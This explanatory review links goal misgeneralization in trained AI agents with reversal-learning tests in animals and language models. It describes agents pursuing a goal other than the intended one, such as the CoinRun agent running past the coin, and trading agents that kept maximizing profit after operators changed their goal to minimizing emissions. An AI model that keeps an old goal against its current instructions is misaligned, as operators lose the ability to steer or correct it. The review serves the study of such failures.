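# Using animal tests of behavioral flexibility to study how AI agents generalize their goals

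## Goals, capabilities and unfamiliar situations

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers intended. It is hard to spot in training because, in familiar situations, an agent with the wrong goal can behave just like one with the right goal. Comparative psychologists, who study learning and cognition across animal species, have dealt with a similar difficulty for over a century. A rat that runs straight to the food in a maze may have learned where the food is, memorized a sequence of turns, or learned to approach the lamp above the dish. Psychologists find out which by switching the rewarded choice, blocking the direct path, making the food worthless, or presenting familiar features in new combinations. Experimenters can make the same kinds of changes to an AI agent's environment.

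### How reward shapes a policy

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent, here a program that acts, by means of numerical rewards. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

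G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a single reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17, so training favors the shorter route.

In most modern systems the policy is a neural network whose behavior depends on its weights, the many adjustable numbers inside it. The agent acts and receives rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions followed by a higher return become more likely. This cycle repeats, often for millions of steps. Thorndike's law of effect describes much the same pattern in animals, whose behavior grows stronger when it has good consequences and weaker when it has bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* traces the tools of reinforcement learning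 back to research on animal learning.

Reward acts on the agent by changing its weights. Once the designers freeze the weights, the network keeps turning observations into actions whether or not any reward follows, and it need not contain a record of what the reward was for. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the consequence with two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, that both score well on the training situations but act differently elsewhere. The training score does not distinguish between them, so which one a training run produces depends on the network's inductive biases (the kinds of solution its design and learning algorithm reach most readily) and on chance, such as its random starting weights.

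*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misspecification, in which designers reward the wrong thing, from goal misgeneralization, which can occur even when the reward is exactly right.

### The CoinRun experiment

The standard demonstration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022; first circulated in 2021), which used a simple platform game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which also ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers trained a network whose only input was the pixels on the screen, for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The levels varied enough that memorizing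 a few sequences of moves would not have worked. The researchers then placed the coin at a random reachable spot and let the agent play with no further training.

The agent dodged enemies and cleared obstacles as before, generally ignored the coin, and carried on to the end of the level.

A success rate alone would have given a misleading picture of this behavior. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple script that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong and colleagues attributed the remaining 3.63 percentage points to the trained agent's skill at staying alive. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own replication, the agent's average reward hardly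 changed. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy blind to coins would have, so the coin may have had a weak influence on its behavior. Langosco's and Armstrong's teams used different baselines, so their figures are not directly comparable.

In training, "go right" and "go to the wall" had led to the same place. To find out which the agent was pursuing instead of the coin, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going. This is a conflict test, in which two candidate goals that coincided in training call for different choices. Moving the coin tests whether the agent pursues the coin or the right-hand end, and opening the wall tests whether it pursues the wall or rightward movement.

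The failure was easy to prevent once its cause was known. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often at test. Shah and colleagues found that scattering it over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. The network could evidently learn about coins, but the original training did not require it to. Shah and colleagues point out that it is harder to anticipate every feature that training happens to hold fixed.

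The CoinRun result is early and comes from a modest network in one game, but later work has found the same failure elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports it in grid worlds when agents train on randomly varied levels. It occurs less when training favors the levels where the agent's reward falls furthest short of what it could have earned. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies such failures across more than 100 training pipelines.

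### Wrong goal or missing skill

The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to pursue, both in training and outside it. In CoinRun, it is the coin. The learned goal is the outcome, among a stated set of candidates, that the trained agent's choices favor. If the candidates are the coin and the right-hand end, the CoinRun agent's learned goal is the right-hand end. The definition includes a set of candidates because the same choices usually fit many goals. The term does not imply that the agent wants the outcome. Shah and colleagues likewise say that their own definition requires neither a representation of the goal inside the network nor a desire to pursue it.

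Armstrong and colleagues give a compact formal version. Let R be the reward function that expresses the intended goal, and write opt(R) for a policy that earns the most expected reward under R. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if there is a second reward function, R′, such that:

- in the training environments, the agent behaves approximately like opt(R′) and also like opt(R);
- in the test environments, the agent still behaves approximately like opt(R′), but not like opt(R).

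In CoinRun, R rewards touching the coin and R′ rewards reaching the right-hand end. When the coin is at that end, both functions reward the same behavior. When the coin is somewhere else, only R′ still fits what the agent does.

In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent does badly in the new situation because it cannot act competently there. Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in a 3D world in the correct order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skillfully around the obstacles. It accumulated penalties by doing so, although its inputs included its past rewards and standing still would have brought almost no penalty.

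Shah and colleagues add a condition that Langosco and colleagues leave out. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation. They test this by asking whether a little further tuning would bring out the intended behavior. The CoinRun agent probably passes this test. Armstrong and colleagues trained theirs for another 100,000 steps, one two-thousandth of the original amount, on a reward estimate that picked out the coin. Their company's proprietary algorithm produced two candidate estimates, and a human chose the right one. The agent then collected 71.70% of the coins, and it went back for a coin in a level where the original agent had kept jumping against the far wall.

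Langosco and colleagues tried to measure the difference between the two failures. They compared two explanations of an agent's path: the agent is heading for some goal, or it is following a fixed table of reactions to whatever is in front of it. On a 20-by-20 grid, their calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading straight to the goal's old position were goal-directed, and 0.07 for paths that wandered until they happened to cross a memorized route. The researchers had written the rules that generated these paths, so the calculation sorts clear cases correctly, but they did not test it on unclear ones. They report that it becomes intractable in large environments.

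Capability failures and goal failures need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world changes and one of what is rewarding. Improving the world model should reduce capability failures, but if the reward model is biased, doing so also makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome.

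### Goals from training and goals from a prompt

The CoinRun agent could get a goal only from training. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can also get one from its prompt, the text it receives before it responds. Developers set the model's weights by training it on large amounts of text and usually also by reinforcement learning. An operator can then write "maximize profit" into the system prompt, the part of the prompt that holds standing instructions. This instruction doesn't change the weights, and it affects the model only while it remains in the prompt.

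A goal that a language model infers from its prompt can also misgeneralize. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten sample dialogues in which the computer asks the user for unknown values and then evaluates an arithmetic expression. Every expression had exactly two unknowns. Given "6 + 2", which has none, the model asked what 6 was before it answered. The examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least once". The model's behavior matched the second, even though the prompt told it to give the value once it knew all the variables.

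In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models run a simulated stock portfolio for 15 steps with instructions to maximize profit. They then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimizing emissions and let the same model continue for ten more steps with its earlier messages still in view. Some models switched at once, but others, including Qwen3-235B, consistently kept pursuing profit. The result bears on how training shaped the models' tendency to follow current instructions that conflict with their own past behavior. It cannot show that training gave some models a lasting preference for profit, because the weights were the same before and after the edit. The wording of the instruction also matters. *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier evaluation of language-model agents, found that agents kept to their goal better when the prompt told them emphatically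 that it was their only one.

A test that replaces an agent's prompt can look similar to a test that changes the environment of an agent trained to play a game. If the agent fails the first, the developer may only need to rewrite a sentence of the prompt, but fixing a failure on the second usually takes more training.

### Behavioral flexibility

Psychologists use "behavioral flexibility" to mean changing behavior appropriately when circumstances change. *Behavioral flexibility* (Lea, Chow and colleagues, 2020) counted 1,867 publications that had used the term by the end of 2018. They applied it to things as different as food traditions that vary between troops of monkeys, the speed with which an animal drops a choice that is no longer rewarded, and the opening of puzzle boxes. These abilities do not reliably go together. Among common mynas in Australia, the birds that were good at solving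 new problems were not reliably good at switching choices when the rewarded option changed. Lea and colleagues identify the term's core meaning as a trait that frees an animal from the constraints of instinct and lets it adapt efficiently to variation in its environment.

Lea and colleagues' more useful contribution to the study of goals is a model that separates what an animal has learned from what it visibly does. Each possible response has a hidden strength. Reward multiplies the strength of the response just made by 1 + a, non-reward multiplies it by 1 − b, and all the strengths are then rescaled to add up to 1. A separate setting governs how strengths turn into choices. Lea and colleagues simulated learners with ten possible responses until each learner had made the correct one nine times out of ten. The average strength of the correct response was then 0.64 under one setting and 0.98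 under another. When a different response was rewarded instead, the first group needed 86 responses on average to master it and the second needed 193. Lea and colleagues do not suppose that their formula describes anything physical in a brain, but the simulation shows how equal performance in training can hide a difference that appears only after a change. The same problem arises with θ₁ and θ₂.

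Flexibility is not always beneficial. Among European shags, a diving seabird, females that returned more consistently to the same patches of sea tended to hatch their eggs earlier and were in better condition. For an AI agent, the value of flexibility also depends on whether its behavior or its goal is supposed to change. An animal in a reversal experiment has to drop its old choice, but it still wants the food. The CoinRun agent likewise needed a new route to the same goal. A language model with an edited prompt, however, has to give up the goal itself, so continuing to pursue it is a mistake.

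Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, argue that AI researchers should borrow the methods of animal psychology because tests designed for humans can make a system appear to have abilities it lacks or hide abilities it has. They illustrate the second error with dogs. Researchers concluded from early studies that dogs could not keep track of a hidden object after the experimenter had moved it in a container. Later work found that the container distracted the dogs, and other measures suggest that they can keep track of the object.

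### Probe trials

The psychologists Heyes and Dickinson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that to identify the mental state behind an action, one must determine "what the animal would have done if its circumstances had been different". Changing the circumstances answers that question only until the animal learns about the change. If the experimenter rewards the correct choice on the first changed trial, the second trial partly measures what the animal learned from the first. Experimenters therefore use probe trials, which give no feedback, so that the animal doesn't learn from the test itself. With animals, they can only approximate this. Under the learning rule of Lea and colleagues, an unrewarded response loses strength, so over enough probe trials the animal learns from the missing food. Reversal experiments deliberately keep the feedback because they study how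 quickly the animal changes its choice.

AI agents make better subjects in this respect. Langosco and colleagues froze the weights, and their network kept no memory from one screen image to the next, so they could run any number of test levels without changing the agent. Freezing the weights is not enough for agents whose input includes feedback. The sphere-visiting agent received its past rewards as an input, and a language model's input at each step is the whole conversation, including any sign of how well it is doing. With such agents, the experimenter must also keep feedback out of the input or start each trial afresh.

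Even a clean probe trial needs interpretation. When the CoinRun agent runs past the coin, it may be pursuing the right-hand end, or, as Langosco and colleagues note, it may not recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place. Making the coin invisible showed that the coin was not steering the agent, but did not show why. Menon and colleagues were similarly unsure whether the models that kept maximizing profit had missed the edit to the prompt or kept the old goal despite it. An agent that falls into the first pit never gets far enough to reveal a preference. Interpreting each test therefore means determining whether the agent kept its goal, distorted it, lost the skill to pursue it, or failed to notice that the situation had changed.

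## Reversal learning in animals

Reversal learning is one of the most common tests of behavioral flexibility. An experimenter rewards one of two choices until the animal reliably picks it, then rewards the other instead and records how long the animal takes to switch.

### The procedure

In *Behavioral flexibility is manipulable and it improves flexibility and innovativeness*, Logan, Lukas and colleagues (2023) ran a typical reversal learning test with great-tailed grackles, birds from Central America that have spread rapidly across the United States. Each bird faced a light gray tube and a dark gray tube, turned so that the bird could not see inside. One shade always held food. The bird could look into one tube per trial, and the researchers varied which side each shade was on, so a bird that always went left would find food only about half the time.

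The first stage, acquisition, lasted until the bird had chosen correctly in 17 of its last 20 trials. A bird choosing at random has about a 0.1% chance of doing that well in any given 20 trials. The researchers then moved the food to the other shade without any signal, keeping the type of food the same, and continued until the bird met the criterion again.

Small details of the procedure affect the score. Logan and colleagues at first counted a choice whenever a bird's head crossed a line on the table, but the bird could cross the line without seeing whether the tube held food. Some recorded choices therefore taught it nothing, which made its learning look slower than it was. They changed the rule so that a choice counted only when the bird bent down to look inside. The timing of the reversal matters too. In some experiments it comes at the same point in every session, so an animal can use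 elapsed time as its cue to switch. Rayburn-Reeves and Cook examine this possibility in *The Organization of Behavior Over Time*.

The usual measure is the number of trials the animal needs to reach the new criterion. Researchers also count perseverative errors, which HED, a standard vocabulary for describing experiments, defines as continued selection of the previously rewarded stimulus. When there are only two options, every error fits that definition, so researchers often divide errors by stage. They count errors as perseverative while the animal still picks the old option more often than chance, which suggests trouble abandoning it. They treat later errors as part of learning the new choice, and these suggest trouble settling on it. Lukas, McCune and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the grackle data in *Bayesian reinforcement learning models reveal how great-tailed grackles improve their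 behavioral flexibility* and found that birds chose correctly in only 25% of the first 20 trials after their first reversal. That is 15 errors, compared with about 10 expected from random choice.

A reversal can also reveal differences that don't appear during initial learning. In another grackle study, *Risk-sensitive learning is a winning strategy for leading an urban invasion*, males took 35 trials on average to learn the first choice and females took 36. After the reversal, males took 67 and females took 81.

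### The delta rule

A simple learning rule explains why reversal is usually gradual. The learner keeps a value V for each option, which is its estimate of the reward that option will bring. After each trial, it moves the value part of the way toward what it received:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward, 1 for food and 0 for none. The difference r − V is the prediction error, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that error the learner corrects on each trial. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule for a single cue. When several cues are presented together, the full rule uses one prediction error for all of them.

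Suppose that α is 0.2 and that an animal has fully learned that option A is rewarded and option B isn't, so V(A) = 1 and V(B) = 0. The experimenter then reverses the rewards. The animal chooses A and gets nothing, so V(A) drops to 1 + 0.2 × (0 − 1) = 0.8. What happens next depends on whether this result also changes V(B). The animal might treat the missing reward as a sign that B would have been rewarded, and update V(B) as if it had chosen B and received r = 1.

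| Unrewarded choices of A | V(A) | V(B) if each loss on A also raises B | V(B) if the learner updates only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.00 |

If losses on A also raise the value of B, the two values cross after four losses. A greedy learner, which always picks the option with the higher value, then switches to B on the fifth trial. If the learner updates only A, the value of A after n losses is 0.8ⁿ, which shrinks but never reaches zero, so the greedy learner never tries B and never finds the food.

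Real animals do sample the other option. Lukas and colleagues leave the unchosen option's value unchanged in their model, but they add a choice rule that makes some exploration inevitable:

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(V(A) − V(B))))

λ measures how sensitive the animal is to the difference in value. At λ = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high λ it almost always chooses the option it values more. For a bird that has just learned to prefer A, Lukas and colleagues set the starting values at 0.7 for A and 0.1 for B. The rule then gives the bird a 7% chance of trying B on the first trial after the reversal if λ is 4.2, and 13% if λ is 3.2.

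Estimating both a bird's learning rate and its sensitivity to differences in value requires data from before and after a reversal. During acquisition, a bird that learns slowly but acts on tiny differences in value can make much the same choices as one that learns quickly but responds less strongly to those differences. The two birds behave differently once the food moves. Lukas and colleagues fitted their model to simulated birds whose true learning rates and sensitivities they knew. With data from a single phase, they underestimated the learning rates and greatly overestimated the sensitivities, but with data from both phases, they recovered the true values.

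### Inferring that the rule has flipped

A delta-rule learner with fixed settings relearns just as slowly at every reversal. But an animal that understands that exactly one tube holds food, and that the food sometimes moves, could switch after a single error, because finding the usual tube empty shows that the food has moved.

When rewards are unreliable, an animal needs more evidence to infer a reversal. Suppose the correct option is rewarded 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%. An unrewarded choice of the previously correct option is then four times as likely if the options have switched as if they have not. An animal that initially believes there is a 5% chance of a switch should raise that to 17% after one such result, 46% after two and 77% after three. If many past reversals have taught it to start at 25%, one such result should raise its estimate to 57%. A study of 89 macaques, described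 in an abstract in *Sample records for reversal learning task*, modeled their choices by combining evidence of a reversal with a prior belief in reversals that grew with experience. The animals belonged to 12 groups with brain lesions and a control group, and all the groups reversed faster as they experienced more reversals.

Experimenters look for such improvement with serial reversal, switching the rewarded option back and forth many times. Most species tested so far improve, according to Lukas and colleagues. *Learning to learn* (Thomas, 2019) describes young monkeys that learned to go to one arm of a Y-shaped maze and then to the other. After a number of reversals, one unrewarded trial was often enough to make them switch.

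Improvement across reversals is good evidence of behavioral flexibility only if the animals had to discover each switch. Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues (2017), in *Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus*, point out that researchers in earlier octopus studies had pretrained the animals on the newly correct stimulus. This pretraining revealed part of what the animals were supposed to learn.

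The psychologist Harry Harlow showed in 1949 that monkeys can apply what they learned from earlier problems to objects they have never seen. He gave them 344 problems, each with a new pair of objects, one of which hid a reward. The monkeys could only guess on the first trial of each problem, so their accuracy on the second trial measured how much they had learned from a single outcome. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that second-trial accuracy was 52% on the first eight problems and over 90% on the last 112. Harlow called this improvement the formation of a learning set, or learning how to learn. The monkeys seemed to have learned a rule that applied to any pair, often called "win-stay, lose-shift", which means repeating a choice that was rewarded and abandoning one that wasn't.

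The same rule solves a reversal, and there is some evidence that animals transfer it. In experiments by Ronald Schusterman that Medin reviews, chimpanzees practiced reversals with a single pair of objects. When they moved on to problems with new objects, they immediately did well on the second trial. But in one experiment with monkeys, 2,000 trials on six fixed problems gave them no advantage with new ones. Five other monkeys did transfer at once, after practicing with every pairing of just four objects. An object that was correct in one problem was often wrong in the next, so these monkeys had a lot of experience with reversals.

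It is less certain that these animals had learned an abstract rule. A monkey following win-stay, lose-shift perfectly would do equally well whether its first guess was right or wrong, but in the studies Medin reviews, well-practiced monkeys generally did better after a wrong one. Harlow attributed some of their mistakes to a tendency to explore the object they had not chosen. Medin argues that learning sets can arise without abstraction if the feedback monkeys get from expecting a reward generalizes from one problem to the next. His theory also fits what monkeys remember about individual objects, which rule-based theories had not fully explained.

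### Training grackles to be more flexible

Logan and colleagues tested whether practice with reversals makes an animal more flexible in other situations. They caught wild grackles in Arizona and randomly assigned them to two groups. Eight birds completed serial reversal training, which ended when a bird had passed two reversals in a row within 50 trials each. This took six to eight reversals. Eleven control birds had one reversal and then a similar number of trials with two yellow tubes that both held food.

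The trained birds needed a median of 75 trials for their first reversal and 40 for their last. The control birds needed 70 for their single reversal. The stopping rule partly guaranteed the trained birds' improvement, since a bird could finish only by becoming fast. However, reversals also became faster with practice in an analysis that included a ninth bird, which never met the rule.

Lukas and colleagues then used their model to work out what had changed. The birds' average learning rate rose from 0.03 to 0.07, and their sensitivity fell from 4.2 to 3.2. Both changes suit a task in which the tubes are reliable but the food keeps moving, because a bird should learn a lot from each outcome and keep checking the other tube. The proportion of correct choices in the first 20 trials after a reversal rose from 25% to 35%. The birds improved in different ways. Burrito, which ended with a learning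 rate of 0.08 and a sensitivity of 2.1, found the food quickly after a switch but still sometimes looked in the wrong tube. Habanero, which ended at 0.06 and 4.8, took longer to switch but then rarely made a mistake.

No grackle learned to switch after one error and then stay with the new choice, a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. Logan and colleagues suggest that wild birds benefit from continuing to explore because they are used to food sources that are only sometimes reliable. Lukas and colleagues similarly contrast the grackles with laboratory-raised animals, many of which do adopt this strategy. Whatever the explanation, the grackles show that an animal can roughly halve its reversal time by adjusting how it learns, without working out that the rule has reversed.

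Both groups of birds then tried two puzzle boxes, one wooden and one plastic, each with four ways of getting at food. Once a bird mastered one way, the researchers disabled it and timed how long the bird took to try another. On the wooden box, trained birds solved 1.2 more options on average than control birds but were no quicker to try a new one. On the plastic box, trained birds tried a new option sooner but did not solve more. Lukas and colleagues found that birds with either high or low sensitivity solved more options than those in between, while learning rate had no clear effect on the number solved. Each of these comparisons used 11 to 15 birds, and when Logan and colleagues rechecked three of their results, leaving out a single bird changed one of them. The training probably affected how the birds approached the boxes, but there are too few data to say exactly how.

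### Comparing species

Ranking species by how fast they reverse would mean little, because researchers test different groups of animals in different ways. *Flexible behavior or flexible methods?* reviews 206 studies from 2014 to 2023, divided into eight groups: invertebrates, fishes, amphibians and reptiles, birds, rodents, non-human primates, humans, and other mammals. In 99% of the studies, researchers tested only one of these groups. The number of reversals differed more than threefold between groups. Nearly all studies of fishes, invertebrates, and amphibians and reptiles used a single reversal, so they could not have detected improvement with practice. According to an earlier version of the review, the median study of humans required 90% correct choices, while studies of birds, fishes and invertebrates most often required 80–84%. In two-thirds of the amphibian and reptile studies, researchers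 kept training the animals after they had met the criterion, compared with fewer than 30% of studies of other groups.

Differences like these can create an apparent gap in ability. With a sensitivity of 2.1, Burrito would choose correctly only 89% of the time under the choice rule, even if the bird had learned the values perfectly, with 1 for the correct tube and 0 for the other. It can be expected to pass a criterion of 80% soon after it has learned where the food is, but it needs a lucky run to pass a criterion of 90%, and waiting for one makes it look like a slow learner. Under the delta rule, training past the criterion also pushes the value of the old choice closer to 1, so that value takes longer to fall when the reward moves.

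Using the same procedure for every species would remove these differences, but the procedure could still suit some species' senses better than others'. In the 1960s, psychologists began to rank species by their second-trial accuracy on learning-set problems. Thomas recounts that a rhesus monkey reached 85% after 400 problems, while a rat and a squirrel reached 60% after 1,800. John Warren, who had proposed the comparison, gave up on it in 1974. The problems were visual, and primates see better than most mammals, so researchers couldn't tell poor learning from poor eyesight. In a later experiment with scented ping-pong balls, three rats averaged 87% on the second trial after 15 practice problems.

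The ManyManys consortium has begun a large comparison of reversal learning across species. In *MM1 study kickoff flyer*, Alessandroni and Prétôt (2026) invited laboratories to collect reversal data on any species using a shared protocol. The protocol will make the scores easier to compare, although the researchers will still have to judge whether the same cues are equally clear to a fish and a parrot.

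### Reversing the means and reversing the goal

An ordinary reversal changes which action earns the reward, but not the reward itself. The grackle gets the same food before and after the switch, but from a different tube. A quick reversal therefore shows that an animal is flexible about how it gets the reward, but doesn't show what its goal is.

A learner that follows the delta rule can reverse successfully, given some exploration, even though it stores only one number per tube. It doesn't record whether the tube held a peanut or a worm, or anything else about the outcome. Similarly, if the designers moved the coin to the left-hand end and resumed training, the CoinRun agent would probably learn to run left. It might have learned to pursue the coin, or it might have replaced "go right" with "go left", and the reversal score would be the same in both cases.

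Slow reversal is just as hard to interpret. Logan and colleagues also tried the task on a touchscreen, where the grackles had to choose between a pentagon and a diamond. The four birds they tested needed hundreds more trials to form each preference than they had with the tubes. Shapes can be harder to learn than shades, but the difference is smaller in other birds, and grackles had coped with the same touchscreen in a different task. The researchers suggest that the birds may have found it rewarding to make the screen do something, which it did after every choice, right or wrong. If so, they were competently pursuing a different goal. The researchers also suggest that mistakes may have wasted so little time that the birds had no reason to hurry. The number of trials to criterion cannot distinguish between these explanations.

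To reverse the goal, an experimenter would keep the result of each action fixed and change which result the animal wants. Suppose a hungry bird learns that the light tube holds food and the dark tube holds water. In an ordinary reversal, the food and water change places, and the bird, still hungry, should switch to the dark tube. In a reversal of the goal, the contents stay where they are, but the bird has recently eaten and is now thirsty. It should again switch to the dark tube, this time because it wants water. If the experimenter makes both changes at once, the bird should stay with the light tube, which now holds the water.

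The first choice after the change from hunger to thirst is the most informative. A delta-rule learner trained only while hungry has a high value for the light tube and a low one for the dark tube, and thirst does not change either value. It will usually go to the light tube until enough poor outcomes have lowered that tube's value. A bird that has learned what each tube contains can go straight to the water. Experimenters use the same logic when they make a trained reward worthless and test whether the animal keeps working for it.

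Menon and colleagues attempted a goal reversal by editing their trading agents' prompt so that a different result counted as success, while each trade still had the same effects. If an agent keeps pursuing its old goal of profit, flexibility about means can make the failure worse. When its favorite stock disappears from the market, an inflexible agent may get stuck, while a flexible one will find another way to make money.

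## Reversal tests on language models

A language model can go through a whole reversal experiment without any change to its weights. The experimenter lists the model's earlier choices and their outcomes in the prompt, asks for the next choice, and adds the result to the list. The model learns only from this list during the test, so deleting it would return the model to its starting point.

When making its next choice, the model may use the outcomes in the list to work out which option is now rewarded, which is belief updating. It may also repeat the most common kind of action in the list regardless of the outcomes, which is closer to habit. If the prompt assigns a goal, the model should follow that goal even when most of the listed actions served a different one. The experiments below differ in which of these they test, and only those that change or suspend an assigned goal give direct evidence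 about goals.

### Two options with unreliable rewards

In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three models play a space explorer choosing between two planets, E and V. Each visit won or lost 100 gold coins. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that the better planet could change several times and that even the better one would sometimes cost coins, and required them to answer with a single letter. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2, all since superseded, each played 200 runs of 250 trials on each of two schedules.

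The game moved between three phases. In one, planet E won 80% of the time and planet V 20%. In another the odds were reversed, and in the third both planets won 50% of the time. A phase ended when the model had picked the target planet in at least 7 of its last 10 choices, or after 16 trials at the latest. The target was the better planet or, in the even phase, the planet that had most recently been worse. On the fixed schedule, the order was E better, even, V better, and then E better again. On the random schedule, each phase was equally likely to lead to either of the other two.

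| Player | Schedule | Switches after a loss | Perseveration (trials) | Regret (coins) | Wins in 250 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 4% | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 4% | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 24% | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 21% | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24% | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 21% | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
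| Humans | Reference data | 50% | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

Perseveration here is the number of consecutive trials at the start of a new phase on which the player chooses the planet that used to be better. Regret is the expected loss from not choosing the better planet, summed over up to 20 trials after a switch.

All three models repeated a winning choice more than 93% of the time, but they switched after a loss much less often than humans did. Wang and colleagues interpret this as under-reaction to losses. That fairly describes DeepSeek, but a single loss is weak evidence when the better planet loses a fifth of the time, so the human rate is not an ideal. A player should usually wait for a second or third loss before switching, unless it already expects a reversal. Gemini-3 switched less than half as often as humans after a loss, yet it won almost as many trials on the random schedule.

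A player choosing at random would win 125 trials, because the two planets' chances of winning average 50% in every phase. DeepSeek won only 84 on the fixed schedule. A player that always chose E would win about 110, even though the phases in which E is worse last the full 16 trials and the phase in which it is better ends quickly. A player that gave up the worse planet only as each phase ended would win just 75, fewer than one that never switched, because it would start the next uneven phase with the wrong planet again.

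The perseveration scores on the random schedule are probably inflated. The measure counts how many trials a player stays with the planet that was better in the last uneven phase. On the fixed schedule, the next uneven phase always favors the other planet. On the random schedule, the even phase can lead back to the phase before it, so in a quarter of the scored phases the old favorite is the better planet again, and choosing it is correct but still counts as perseveration. Gemini-3's reported average of 10.1 could result from staying with the better planet for about 18 trials in these phases and perseverating for 7.2 trials in the others. Runs of 18 trials are possible because the count evidently continues into later phases. DeepSeek's averages of 19.6 and 27.4 show this, since both are longer than any single phase.

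These phases also lower average regret, since a model that repeats its previous choice adds none in them. Wang and colleagues found that unpredictable changes made the models more persistent but reduced their regret. Much of that pattern could come from the scoring.

The researchers also fitted the delta rule to the choices, with separate learning rates for wins (coded as 1) and losses (coded as −1). On the fixed schedule, the learning rate for losses was 0.026 for DeepSeek, 0.12 for GPT-5.2, 0.26 for Gemini-3 and 0.76 for humans. At these rates, a planet with a value of 1 would have to lose 27 times in a row for DeepSeek before its value fell below zero, six times for GPT-5.2, three times for Gemini-3 and once for a human. Gemini-3 learned about as much from losses as from wins, but small differences in value were enough to determine its choice, which also makes a player persistent. The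 estimates changed when the researchers let each outcome also move the value of the unchosen planet in the opposite direction. The estimates describe the choices under a particular rule and do not identify a mechanism inside the network.

This experiment tests belief updating. The goal of winning coins never changes, so a model that perseverates may simply be pursuing coins badly.

A model's choices can also stay the same while its probabilities change. *S1CogBench* (2026) gave psychology experiments to small, fast decision models, including a task in which the better of two options reverses. A model called Minitaur chose option F on all 800 trials because the probability it reported for F, which ranged from 0.56 to 0.93, never fell below one half. Three other models adapted. Intern, for example, chose the new best option 42% of the time in the first five trials after a reversal and 91% of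 the time in trials 15 to 19. The remaining four still chose it only 43% to 55% of the time in the later trials.

### Inferring that every answer has flipped

A quick switch between two options could mean that a model inferred a change of rule or only that it lowered the value of one option. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) uses a design that distinguishes the two. Each session had four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq", each with a correct response of left or right. A correct response earned $25 or $5, and a wrong one earned nothing. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct responses to all four words flipped without warning.

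Suppose that "baf" comes up first after a flip and the old answer fails. A learner that stores a separate value for each word updates only its value for "baf", so it still gives the old, wrong answer when "teq" appears. A learner that has worked out there are two sets of answers can change its response to "teq" before seeing any feedback on it. The first appearance of a second word after a flip can therefore distinguish the two kinds of learner.

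Zeng and Wang classified a session as showing inference if accuracy on these trials, across all its flips, was significantly above 50%. They first excluded sessions in which the learner had not mastered the words before the flips. In the sessions classified as showing inference, humans were over 90% correct on the informative trial and models about 80%. Zeng and Wang take this as evidence that humans and models recover in a strikingly similar way, but they had selected the sessions by accuracy on that same trial. With roughly 9 to 15 flips in a session, a learner has to be right at least three-quarters of the time to pass the test, so the selected sessions were guaranteed a high average.

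The share of sessions that passed is more informative. It was 16.2% among 11 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Before sorting, their accuracy on the informative trial was 45%, slightly worse than guessing. Learning word by word would push accuracy toward zero and perfect inference toward 100%, so this average probably mixes the two. Proprietary models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, generally passed more often than the open-weight ones, and humans passed much more often than models.

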